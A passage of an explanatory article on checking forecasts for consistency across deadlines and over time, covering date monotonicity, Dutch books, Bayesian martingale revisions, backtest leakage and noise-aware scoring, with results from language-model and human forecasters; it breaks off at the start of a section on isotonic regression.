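# Testing whether forecasts are consistent over time: deadline order and belief revisions

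## Two ways to test forecasts across time

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) that gives the chance of an event. Meteorologists, economists, prediction markets and, more recently, language models produce them. The ordinary way to judge a forecast is to wait for its resolution, when the question settles as yes (1) or no (0), and then measure how far off the forecast was. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

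Consistency tests compare a forecaster's answers with each other, so they can find faults before anyone knows the outcome. Two of these tests concern time. The first takes forecasts made on the same day about whether an event will happen by each of several deadlines, and checks that later deadlines never get lower probabilities. The second follows the forecasts on one question from day to day, and checks whether the changes look like those of a forecaster learning from evidence.

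A "by date" question is about whether an event will happen on or before a stated deadline. To illustrate both tests, suppose two countries are negotiating a treaty. On 1 January, a forecaster estimates the chance that they will sign it by the end of March, June and December. On 1 February, with the treaty still unsigned, the forecaster estimates all three chances again.

| Day of asking | Signed by March | Signed by June | Signed by December |
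|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 February | 8% | 30% | 28% |

Each row is a deadline curve, the probabilities a forecaster gives on one day for the same event happening by each of several dates. Each column is a forecast history, the successive probabilities for one fixed question. A revision is the change from one forecast to the next, such as the change of −12 percentage points in the December column. All the forecasts in a column must have the same deadline. "Will they sign within six months?", asked every month, is a new question each time because the deadline moves with the date it is asked.

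### Along a row: a rule of logic

The second row contains a mistake. A treaty signed by June has also been signed by December, so the December figure cannot be lower than the June figure. This rule, that a deadline curve never falls as the deadline gets later, is called date monotonicity. The difference between two neighbouring figures is the probability that the countries sign between those two deadlines. On 1 January the forecaster gave 15% to April–June and another 15% to July–December. On 1 February the figures imply 22% for April–June and −2% for July–December, which is impossible because a probability cannot be negative.

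Deadline order is one case of a wider rule that Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) state in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. When each event in a chain implies the next, the probabilities along the chain must not decrease. For example, winning an election by at least 5% of the vote implies winning by at least 1%. They also say that forecasting systems built on language models usually get each question separately and commonly break even simple rules like this one.

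A bettor could profit from the forecasts in the February row without knowing anything about treaties. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, start from a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that a set of probabilities fits together (is "coherent") exactly when no set of bets at those odds makes money whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Here the bettor sells a contract for 30 cents that pays a dollar if the countries sign by June, and buys the December contract for 28 cents, which leaves 2 cents. If the countries sign by June, the two payments cancel. If they sign between July and December, the bettor collects another dollar. If they don't sign by December, neither contract pays. The bettor therefore makes at least 2 cents in every case.

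So one pair of answers is enough to show a violation, whatever happens to the treaty. (The scoring determines how serious a two-point gap is compared with a twenty-point one.) But Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that a violation proves only that at least one of the answers is wrong, not which one. The 30% may be too high, the 28% may be too low, or both may be off.

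### Down a column: a rule about averages

The December column contains no logical error, although its drop from 40% to 28% in a month makes it look worse than the row. Whether the drop was reasonable depends on what the forecaster learned in January.

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a probability should respond to evidence. The new probability of the event equals the old probability that the event and the evidence both occur, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Suppose the forecaster knew on 1 January that the negotiators would meet later that month and would either publish a draft or fail to. Imagine 100 equally likely ways the year could go. The negotiators publish a draft in 25 of them, and the countries sign by December in 19 of those 25. The countries also sign by December in 21 of the 75 without a draft, so the forecast on 1 January is 40%. After the meeting,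 Bayes' rule requires the forecast to rise to 19/25, or 76%, if the draft appears, and to fall to 21/75, or 28%, if it does not.

What the rule does constrain is the average over the possible pieces of news. There is a 25% chance of moving to 76% and a 75% chance of moving to 28%, and 0.25 × 76% + 0.75 × 28% = 19% + 21% = 40%, the forecast the year began with. This holds for any numbers. Write T for the signing by December and D for the draft:

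Expected next forecast
= P(D) × P(T given D) + P(not D) × P(T given not D)
= P(T and D) + P(T and not D)
= P(T), the present forecast.

The first line weights each possible new forecast by the chance of the news that leads to it. The second line follows from the definition of Bayesian updating, and the third from the fact that the countries sign either with a January draft or without one. More possible pieces of news only add more terms to the sum. The result, called the martingale property, is that the expected next forecast, given all that is known now, equals the present forecast. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate it with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. After the first toss, it is equally likely to be 50% or 0%, so the average is still 25%.

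Intuitively, a forecaster who expects to be at 35% next month already has the reasons for 35%, and should say 35% today. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) informally describes this property as the direction of belief updates being unpredictable in advance. That is slightly too strong, because only the average change has to be zero. In the treaty example, the direction is quite predictable, since the forecast falls three times out of four, but three chances of losing 12 points balance one chance of gaining 36. The average is also calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities for the news. If those are wrong, her forecasts can drift even though she applies Bayes' rule at every step, which is one of several practical exceptions to the zero-average rule.

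### How much evidence each test needs

It is hard to show from one observation that a forecaster has broken a rule about averages. A Bayesian at 40% can fall to 28% with a probability as high as five in six, provided the forecast rises to 100% in the remaining case. The December column is therefore not evidence of irrationality. A large single revision can be stronger evidence. Augenblick and Rabin note that a Bayesian who puts an event at 5% can move to 100% at most 5% of the time, so an observer who sees that one jump may reject Bayesian updating at the usual 95% confidence level. They also show that many moderate swings within one history can justify the same conclusion if the sum of squared revisions is large enough. In less extreme cases, a single example can hardly distinguish a justified update from a biased one, as He and colleagues say of language models.

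The remedy is to average over many questions. Suppose that many separate questions stood at 40% in January and that their February forecasts averaged 28%. In the least favourable case, where every forecast jumps to 0% or 100%, the average of 20 independent questions has about a one-in-twenty chance of landing more than 21 points from 40%, so a 12-point fall could easily be chance. With 200 questions the margin shrinks to about 7 points, and the same fall would be very hard to explain as chance. The questions have to be independent, which the three columns of the treaty table are not, since one failed meeting in January would move all of them.

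Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, describes a sceptic who tests a forecaster by betting play money at the forecaster's odds. The sceptic is certain to win against a broken deadline curve, but against a drifting forecast history he wins only on average and may lose for a while, so the size of his winnings measures the evidence. If the forecasts are right, his chance of ever turning one unit into a hundred is at most 1%. When forecasts reach several steps ahead, Vovk lets the bets settle at each revised forecast, as futures contracts do, so the sceptic doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

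Asking all the questions on the same day turns the averaging rule into a hard one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes a check of this kind. For the treaty, the forecaster would state the chance of a signature, the chance of a draft, and the chance of a signature with and without the draft. Those four numbers must satisfy the equation above, and one set of answers can break it. But the check covers only what the forecaster says a draft would mean. Only a forecast history can show whether she moves to 76% when the draft actually arrives, and she might well overshoot.

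A forecaster can also pass either test and fail the other. They could give a correctly ordered curve every day but swing up and down from week to week, or revise each column soundly on average but put a row in the wrong order.

### Why test without outcomes

The most obvious reason to check consistency is that the result is available the same day. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking about open questions, waiting for them to resolve and then scoring the forecasts, which can take months or years. For a question about 2035, the score arrives too late for anyone who has to act on the forecast now.

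The usual shortcut is a backtest, which puts past questions to a forecaster who is supposed to know only what was known at the time. This is risky with language models because some of the text a model learns from may postdate the question. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain that ordinary reporting on what happened next is enough to leak the outcome, even if the question itself never appears in the training text. Even a faint memory can improve the score substantially. If memory moves a forecast halfway from what it would otherwise have been towards the outcome, the Brier score improves by three quarters of what full knowledge would bring. They also prove that scores alone cannot separate memory from skill.

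*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured such memories by giving models only a calendar quarter and asking whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. Six of seven modern open models did reliably better than models whose training text ended before the answer was published. The study did not detect a resulting gain in real-time growth forecasts, though its samples were too small to reveal a gain of a few percent. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that language models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent, so telling them to ignore later events is not a dependable fix.

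Web search can also leak answers. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model given only documents without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% to every question. With documents that the date filter had missed and that strongly gave away the answer, its score was 0.108. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found a different kind of leak in "by date" questions in published test sets. One set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have resolved so early if the answer was yes, so a forecaster who knows it is a backtest can infer the answer.

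Zhang and Stadie argue that backtests are still usable with one defensible outside reference, such as a reliably known training cutoff or a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Memory can also distort consistency tests. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a model that had memorised the outcomes would appear perfectly coherent. For example, a model that has memorised that the treaty was signed in May will answer 0%, 100% and 100% for the three deadlines and never need to revise them. Because memory can hide a fault in this way, open questions are better for these tests too.

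### The order of work

The tester first fixes the wording, the deadlines and the days of asking, then collects the forecasts and keeps every answer, including awkward ones. The deadline check comes next because it needs only one day's answers, and because a wrong figure in a row also distorts the revisions in its column. For example, if the forecaster meant 38% for December but wrote 28%, correcting the figure puts the row in order and shrinks the revision from −12 points to −2. After this check, it makes sense to pool the revisions from many questions and look for too much change, or change in a predictable direction.

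Any apparent inconsistency still has to be checked for artefacts. People round their answers, and a language model may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next, a difference as large as the gap in the February row. Two questions that look identical apart from the deadline may also differ in what counts as a signature. The last step is to interpret the results, keeping in mind that coherent forecasts can be inaccurate. A forecaster who gave the treaty a 100% chance for all three deadlines on both days would pass both tests, but would be badly wrong if the countries never signed.

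## Writing and scoring questions that differ only in their deadline

A deadline check compares questions that are identical except for the date. If anything else changes too, a later deadline may deserve a lower probability, and a falling curve proves nothing. So the tester settles the wording before collecting any forecasts, in this order:

1. Define the event, including the borderline cases. For the treaty, does an initialled draft count as a signature?
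2. Fix the start of the window and write it into every question.
3. Fix the resolution rule: who decides, from which source, and in which time zone the deadline falls.
4. Write one template and change only the deadline.
5. Choose how far apart the deadlines lie.
6. Put every question to the forecaster on the same day, with the same background information.
7. Score the answers, with a margin for noise chosen in advance.

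A template for the treaty could read, "Will both governments sign the treaty between 1 January and [deadline], inclusive, according to an announcement by either foreign ministry?" Fluri and colleagues built a set of this kind by asking what the men's 100-metre record would be by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. They asked for a time in seconds rather than a probability, but the logic is similar because a record can only improve.

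Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, used existing questions from Polymarket, a betting site where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens by its deadline, so its price serves as a probability. They removed the date phrase from each question and grouped the contracts whose remaining text matched, which gave 338 "deadline ladders" with a total of 1,551 contracts. They took each deadline from the resolution rule as well as from the question, which is sensible because the two don't always agree.

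A handful of deadlines is usually enough, if they are spaced so that the forecaster should see a real difference between neighbours. Suppose a forecaster gives the treaty a 40% chance over the year, spread evenly. Two deadlines a week apart should then differ by less than one point, and a forecaster whose answers vary by two points will often put them in the wrong order. Deadlines six months apart should differ by about 20 points, so a reversal is a more serious mistake, though a rarer one. More deadlines also mean more comparisons. Five deadlines give 10 pairs, while the 63 that Polymarket listed for a US strike on Iran in 2026 give 1,953.

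Asking on the same day is easy to get wrong with market prices. Fan and colleagues used the last trade in each contract and required only that it fall within the previous three days, so two prices on one ladder can be days apart. News that broke between the trades could push the price for the later deadline below the price for the earlier one, even if no trader was inconsistent.

### Why the curve cannot fall

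Let T be the date on which the countries sign, and say that T is infinite if they never do. Whenever T falls on or before 30 June, it also falls on or before 31 December, so the June outcomes form a subset of the December outcomes. The December outcomes that remain, in which the countries sign between July and December, don't overlap with the June ones, so the probabilities add up:

P(signed by December) = P(signed by June) + P(signed July–December).

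The last term cannot be negative, which gives the rule, and the same argument covers any other pair of deadlines.

On 21 February 2026, a week before the strike, the contract in the Iran ladder for 28 February traded at 0.20, the one for 31 March at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. These prices implied a 20% chance of a strike in the last week of February, 43% in March and 12% in the rest of the year. Each price is the sum of the probabilities for the periods up to its deadline. In the simulation in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025), a perfect forecaster answers each "by this date" question with the equivalent sum, the event's true cumulative distribution at that date.

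The converse also holds. If a curve stays between 0% and 100% and never falls, the increase between neighbouring deadlines is a valid probability of a signature in that period, and the remainder is the probability of no signature by the last deadline. Together these form a probability distribution, so by de Finetti's theorem no set of bets on these contracts can guarantee a profit. Date monotonicity is therefore the only requirement for a deadline curve, taken by itself, to be coherent.

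The two bets against the treaty's February forecasts work whenever the forecast probability falls as the deadline gets later. If the forecaster gives 30% by June and 20% by December, the bettor again sells the June contract and buys the December one, this time collecting a net 10 cents from the two trades.

| When the countries sign | Cash in hand | June contract (sold) | December contract (bought) | Bettor's gain |
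|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 June | +0.10 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| July to December | +0.10 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.10 |
| Not by 31 December | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |

The gain is always at least 0.10, the size of the drop. If the forecaster had said 20% by June and 30% by December, the same pair of bets would cost 10 cents at the start, and the bettor would lose that money in the first and third cases.

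### Questions that only look ordered

The tester can apply the subset argument to a pair of questions before using it, by trying to describe a course of events in which the earlier question resolves yes and the later one resolves no. If she can, the pair has no fixed order.

| Earlier question | Later question | How the answers can be yes, then no |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by the end of 2029? | Signed in 2030? | The countries sign in 2028. |
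| Does Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October? | The same at the end of December? | Russia loses ground in November. |
| Signed by June, counting from 1 January? | Signed by December, counting from 1 April? | The countries sign in February. |
| Signed by June, according to press reports? | Signed by December, according to an official treaty register? | The press reports a signing that the register never records. |
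| No blockade of Taiwan before September? | No blockade of Taiwan before December? | A blockade begins in October. |

The mistake in the first row is treating a period as a deadline. "In 2030" covers a single year, so a forecaster can reasonably give it a lower probability than the years before it. "By 2030" is ambiguous, because some readers take it to include 2030 and others don't. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues give an example question whose title says SpaceX must land people on Mars "before 2030", but whose detailed rule accepts a landing up to 31 December 2030. Next to a question with a deadline of 30 June 2030, it would appear to have the earlier deadline when it actually has the later one. Using the same full calendar date in the title and the rule avoids these problems.

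The Donbas question comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which varies the percentage and keeps the date fixed. This is a valid order check because controlling 75% of a region implies controlling 70%. Varying the date instead would not be valid, because a side can later lose territory it controls. Another of the paper's questions is whether Nvidia's share price will close below a given level "on any day in 2026". The deadline in this question can be varied, because once the price has closed below the level, the answer is yes for every later deadline. Most questions about states can be turned into questions about events in the same way, by asking whether the state will hold on any day up to the deadline.

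The blockade row, also adapted from that paper, uses the question "No blockade by this date". Its probability should fall as the deadline moves later, because a longer window leaves more chances for a blockade. A program that checks for rising probabilities in every set would mark a sound forecaster as wrong on every such question. The tester has to record the expected direction for each set of questions or leave out the negative ones.

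A question with a later deadline may be posted after the earlier one and count only events since its own posting, a difference in start date that is easy to miss. Resolution sources can also differ when a tester takes the June question from one site and the December question from another. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) reports that prediction markets vary widely in how they specify and settle their contracts, and it models each market as resolving by its own stated rules. Even on a single platform, judging by the event date can give a different answer from the official resolution. Fan and colleagues worked out the answers on their Polymarket ladders from event dates, and these matched the platform's own resolutions for 98% of the markets.

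The form of the answer should also stay the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which some researchers gave the probability that AI would reach human-level performance by certain years, while others gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's forecasts were later. If a probability curve combines both kinds of answer, the change of format alone could make the curve fall or hide a fall.

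### One conversation or several

A tester can ask about each deadline in a fresh conversation or show all the deadlines together and ask for the whole curve.

Asking about each deadline in a separate conversation prevents the forecaster from seeing its June answer when it answers for December. The test then measures whether the answers that different users get on different occasions are consistent. Andrews and Sarkar asked single questions in independent sessions for this reason, to mimic how people ordinarily use language models. When they instead put all 14 of their events (ranges of a share's next-day return) into one query to a single model, its incoherence fell almost to zero.

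Asking for the whole curve is an easier test because the forecaster can see all the dates while putting its answers in order. Failing it would reveal a serious flaw, but passing shows little about the forecaster's answers to separate questions, since a forecaster that sees June and December together can write the larger number second. Asking this way is still useful for getting a usable curve, and some forecasting systems deliberately ask about neighbouring periods. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that took a question about whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn and asked about summer and winter at the same time.

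Asking the questions one after another in the same conversation is a poor compromise, because the forecaster may stick close to its first answer, making the result depend on which deadline came first. A tester who does want several questions in one conversation should shuffle them, as Andrews and Sarkar did when they grouped events. The problem is worse with human forecasters, whose memories can't be wiped between questions. The tester can scatter the questions with different deadlines among many unrelated ones, or give each deadline to a different random group of people. The second method compares the groups' average answers, so it can't show that any individual broke the rule.

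Everything else the model is given also has to stay the same, including remarks that look harmless. In the same experiments, adding the line "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made a model's forecasts less coherent. If a system runs a new web search for each deadline, it may find an encouraging article for June and a discouraging one for December, and give December a lower probability because of the different evidence rather than bad reasoning about dates. Testers who want to isolate the reasoning should therefore supply the same documents for every deadline. If they want to test the system as people use it, they should let it search and count such a drop as an inconsistency.

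### Scoring a falling curve

The simplest score is the largest drop, meaning the most by which the forecast for any earlier deadline exceeds the forecast for any later one. It has to cover all pairs of deadlines, not only neighbouring ones. In the curve 30%, 25%, 20%, each step falls by 5 points, but the first forecast exceeds the last by 10. A second score is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which measures how often the forecaster errs but not how badly. To describe many curves, Yuan and colleagues average the size of the violations, counting a pair in the right order as zero.

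Sure profit measures the drop by how much money a bettor is certain to make from it. The bettor in the 30%/20% example gained 10 cents, but he could have gained 20 by trading two of each contract, so the score needs some limit on his bets. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total that all the contracts could pay at one dollar. The bettor then sells half a June contract, buys half a December contract, and is certain of 5 cents. For a deadline curve, this score always equals half the largest drop. It is also the smallest distance that the forecasts would have to move to become coherent. In the example, June would move down 5 points and December up 5 points, to meet at 25%.

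Paleka and colleagues use a different limit. Their bettor trades against a market maker whose price moves as he buys or sells, so that each further purchase is worth less to him. If the earlier deadline has probability p and the later one has a smaller probability q, his guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

They derive this formula for two wordings of the same question. It also works for a broken deadline pair because the bettor's worst cases are again that both contracts pay or that neither does. For 30% and 20%, V is about 0.013, which is above their failure threshold of 0.01. For the 30% and 28% in the treaty's February row, it is only 0.0005. For 12% and 2%, which is also a 10-point drop, V is 0.045 because the odds fall to about a seventh of their earlier value, whereas going from 30% to 20% cuts them by less than half. V is therefore a better measure than the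 percentage-point drop for rare events. Their other consistency checks use the same unit, so a tester can add up the results. However, a 10-point drop is far easier for a reader to picture than a V of 0.013.

Fluri and colleagues score the order alone. They compute Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the forecasts and the dates, which is 1 when both rise together and −1 when one rises as the other falls, and take (1 − ρ)/2 as the violation. With n deadlines and no ties,

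ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a forecast's rank and its deadline's rank. In the curve 10%, 20%, 30%, 29%, 40%, the third and fourth forecasts have swapped places. Two of the differences are therefore 1 and the rest are 0, so Σd² = 2, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and the score is 0.05. The curve 10%, 20%, 90%, 21%, 95% has the same swap and the same score, although its drop is 69 points and not 1.

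| Curve (%) | Largest drop | Pairs in the wrong order | Sure profit per dollar of contracts | (1 − ρ)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 29, 40 | 1 point | 1 of 10 | 0.5 cents | 0.05 |
| 10, 20, 90, 21, 95 | 69 points | 1 of 10 | 34.5 cents | 0.05 |
| 30, 28, 26, 24, 22 | 8 points | 10 of 10 | 4 cents | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 40 | none | 0 of 10 | none | 0.15 |

The last row arguably shows a worse problem with the rank score. That curve breaks no rule, but its ties lower ρ to 0.71, giving it three times the score of the curve that falls by 69 points. (If all five forecasts are equal, ρ is undefined and the tester has to decide what to record.) Fluri and colleagues count a violation as strong only above 0.2, so the 69-point drop would not count as one. Ranks made sense in their experiment because they were comparing sprint times in seconds with numbers of people who had climbed Everest,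 and ranks put such quantities on a common scale. Probabilities already have a common scale, so ranking them only discards information.

For most purposes, it is enough to report the largest drop and the share of pairs in the wrong order. Both depend on the deadlines chosen. Adding a deadline can never reduce the largest drop or the sure profit, so two forecasters' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

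### How large a drop is more than noise

Measurement noise is the random difference between a recorded forecast and the one the forecaster would give on average. It can put the forecasts for two deadlines in the wrong order even when the forecaster would normally order them correctly. The tester can measure this noise by repeating one question, word for word, in fresh conversations.

Suppose ten runs of the June question give 34, 27, 29, 32, 28, 31, 29, 30, 30 and 30%. The average is 30%. The squared differences from the average add up to 36, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of runs) gives 4, so the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. Ten runs of the December question average 28%, also with a standard deviation of 2 points.

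If a tester has only one answer to each question, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points. A forecaster who follows the rule is most likely to show a drop by chance when their average answers for June and December are equal. Such a forecaster would show a drop of more than 1.645 × 2.83 ≈ 4.7 points one time in twenty. With single answers, the tester should therefore ignore drops below about 5 points, such as a fall from 30% for June to 28% for December.

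Averaging repeated answers lets the test detect smaller violations. The average of ten answers has a standard deviation of 2/√10, or 0.63 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.89 points. The tolerance falls to 1.645 × 0.89 ≈ 1.5 points, so the 2-point gap between the averages now counts as a violation. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, so it is safer to round the tolerance up a little, or to collect more runs when a result is this close.

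The calculation assumes that the tester picked this pair beforehand. If she checks all ten pairs of a five-deadline curve, the chance that at least one fails by luck is much higher than one in twenty. Dividing the 5% by the number of pairs gives 0.5% for each, which raises 1.645 to 2.58 and the tolerance to 2.3 points. The drop from 30% to 28% would then pass again.

A published threshold can't replace measuring a forecaster's own noise. As an alternative to V, Paleka and colleagues divide the drop by √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001) and report a violation if the result exceeds 0.129. They derive this threshold by imagining a forecaster who runs 400 simulations of the world and reports how often the event happened. That forecaster's standard deviation would be 2.5 points at 50% but only 0.7 points at 2%, so the test is rightly stricter near the extremes. Around 30%, however, it tolerates a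 drop of about 8 points. The paper describes the 400 as a setting for strictness and leaves measuring a particular forecaster's noise to later work. Real systems can be much steadier. The system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), which weights all the probabilities that a model might have answered instead of taking only its top choice, varied by no more than 1% between runs. For a forecaster like that, noise would be unlikely to explain even a 3-point drop.

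Market prices can't be sampled repeatedly, because each contract has only one price at a time. Fan and colleagues instead used a tolerance of 0.02, and prices exceeded that tolerance on only 0.6% of the days they examined.

Rounding every answer to the nearest 5% can make the forecasts for two deadlines equal, but it cannot reverse their order. Scoring therefore needs to allow for rounding only when a forecaster rounds some answers and not others. For example, if they round 33% for June to 35% but leave 34% for December unchanged, the forecast drops by one point from the earlier deadline to the later one.

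Some people would object to any tolerance. Fluri and colleagues argue that when the stakes are high, a model that contradicts itself at random is unreliable whatever its average answer, and a user who asks only once does receive the noise. They control for randomness anyway, by taking the median of three or six answers. They reject the more lenient option of passing a forecaster whenever some correctly ordered curve fits inside the spread of its answers. A forecaster with very erratic answers would almost always pass that test. A careful tester reports results for both averaged answers, which show whether the forecaster's underlying view of the dates is coherent, and single answers, which show what a user would get.

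### Flat curves

A forecaster who gives the treaty a 25% chance of being signed by March, by June and by December passes every version of the check, since the rule forbids only a lower probability for a later deadline. These answers imply that the countries have no chance of signing between April and December. That is occasionally reasonable, for example if the only vote on the treaty is in February and a defeat would end the negotiations. More often, identical answers suggest that the forecaster ignored the date.

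The deadline questions alone cannot separate these cases, so the tester also asks, again in a fresh conversation, for the chance that the countries sign between 1 April and 31 December. A forecaster who really believes in the February vote will say 0%. One who says 15% has contradicted the flat curve, because 25% by March and 15% afterwards add up to 40% by December. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* mentions a similar check, in which the chance that a candidate loses by April and the chance that they lose after April should sum to 100%. In general, the two parts should sum to the chance that the event happens at all, which here is 100% only if the candidate is certain to lose eventually.

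This check is stricter than the order rule, since a sum can be too high as well as too low. It also needs its own tolerance, because three answers contribute noise instead of two and because rounding now matters. If the forecaster rounds each answer to a whole percentage, the sum can be off by up to 1.5 points even if the unrounded forecasts are consistent.

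## What deadline checks have found, and how to repair a falling curve

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 kept their forecasts for different years in order. The 50 questions covered sports records, how many people had achieved some feat, and running totals such as the number of new medicines approved in the United States. The models answered each question for five years between 2025 and 2040, reasoning step by step. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations (rank scores above 0.2) on 42.0% of the questions, with a mean score of 0.23. GPT-4 had them on 16.0%, with a mean score of 0.11.

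A score above 0.2 means the forecasts are more than slightly out of order. With five dates, one forecast two places out of position gives a score of 0.15, and one three places out gives 0.30. Ties can't explain a score above 0.2 either, because a correctly ordered curve with some ties scores at most 0.15. GPT-4's forecasts were therefore badly out of order on 8 of the 50 questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's on 21. With so few questions, the margin of error on GPT-4's 16% is about 10 percentage points either way, but the gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

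Both models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. They also concern quantities, not probabilities. A model could correctly treat a running total as never shrinking and still give the treaty a lower chance by December than by June, because avoiding that mistake requires comparing two deadlines that appear in separate conversations.

### Newer tests of nested events

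Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a share's return on a given day would fall in one of four ranges, or in a combination of them. A bettor could make a sure profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. On a deadline curve, where the sure profit is half the largest drop, these profits would correspond to drops of 0.4 and 40 percentage points.

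Some of their events are nested in the same way as deadlines, since a return below −1 is also below 0 and below 1. But every range applies to a particular day, and none of the questions is about whether something will happen by a date. Two of their results may still matter for deadlines. In sets with the same number of questions about two days, tighter constraints between the questions raised GPT-OSS-120B's sure profit by 0.2 cents, as much as its entire score in the basic test. Its score was 0.7 to 0.8 cents when the day was two, five or ten years away, although the wording of those questions differed in other ways too.

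Yuan and colleagues come closer to a deadline check. For each of 1,587 test questions, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write a chain of related questions in which each event implies the next. A second model call rejected faulty chains, and the researchers read 50 of the remaining chains and found no errors. Their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, then answered every question separately. Neighbouring forecasts were out of order by 1.9 points on average, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Averaging ten runs of each question cut this by 53%, so at least half of the disorder came from random variation between runs.

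The paper doesn't say whether any of these chains varies the deadline, and its worked example varies a candidate's margin of victory. The test set includes some questions that appear with several resolution dates, but the consistency scores compare each question only with the variants written for it, so they never compare one date with another.

Paleka and colleagues' "consequence" check is similarly broad, covering any pair of questions in which one event implies the other. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed it on 27% of pairs built from questions on forecasting sites and 18% of pairs built from news articles. The model failed the negation check, in which the chances of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%, more than half the time. A sum can be too high or too low, while an implication is violated only when the implied event gets the lower probability, so the difference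 in failure rates doesn't necessarily mean that the model is better at implications.

None of these figures is a failure rate for deadline curves. The Polymarket ladders are more direct evidence, and Fan and colleagues rarely found prices out of order there. However, traders can make money by correcting a falling curve on a market. No such trading corrects a language model that answers each user separately, so its failure rate could be much higher. Anyone who wants to rely on a particular model's deadline curves will have to test that model.

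### People and the length of the window

People tend to make their curves too flat. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report an experiment on the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave an average of 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament, gave 15% and 24%.

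If the second three months were as dangerous for Assad as the first, a 40% chance over three months would imply 40% + 60% × 40% = 64% over six. The danger could change, but an answer of 41% implies that a government with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three if it survived. It's hard to think of a reason to believe that. The superforecasters' 24% is much closer to the 28% that constant danger would imply given their three-month forecast.

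Both groups would pass a deadline check, since neither average falls. The error appears only when the tester looks at how much the curve rises. Paleka and colleagues connect checks on ordered quantities with scope insensitivity, the tendency to adjust estimates too little for the size of what is being estimated. Here that size is the length of the window.

In surveys on AI timelines, people also give inconsistent dates depending on how the question is worded. Asking for the probability of an event by a fixed year tends to produce later forecasts than asking for the year when it reaches a fixed probability, as in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, though not for every event. In a small check of ten AI milestones from one survey, using a ten-year horizon, the fixed-year wording produced later forecasts for five milestones, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two,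 and a five-to-two split could easily be chance.

Neglect of the window probably doesn't fully explain the survey result. It would lead respondents to overestimate the chance of the event in short windows and underestimate it in long ones, which would shift near forecasts earlier and distant ones later. A shift towards later dates in all forecasts needs another cause, such as respondents reading "what is the chance by 2036?" as an invitation to doubt the event.

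### Asking the forecaster again

The easiest way to repair a falling curve is to show the forecaster all the deadlines together and ask for a probability for each. The single-query result from Andrews and Sarkar suggests that a model can often produce coherent probabilities when it is given all the deadlines at once.

But making forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 its earlier forecasts for each group of related questions, listed the rules the forecasts had to satisfy, and asked it to revise them. The revisions removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse, even though the researchers had instructed the model not to make arbitrary adjustments just to force consistency. The model had the questions and its earlier forecasts but not the reasoning behind them, so it had little basis for deciding which forecast to change.

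Another option is to ask for the probability that the event happens in each period and add up the answers. Suppose the treaty forecaster gives 8% for a signature by March, 22% for April–June and 12% for July–December. The deadline curve is then 8%, 30% and 42%. It can't fall, because no answer is negative, and it is flat only where the forecaster gives a period no chance. But errors accumulate. If each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the December figure, a sum of three answers, has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the total exceeds 100%, the tester has to scale the answers down or ask again.

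### The nearest curve that does not fall

Sometimes nobody can ask the forecaster again, for example when the forecasts come from an old survey. Isotonic regression repairs the curve using only the numbers. It finds the non-falling curve that is nearest to the original, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand:

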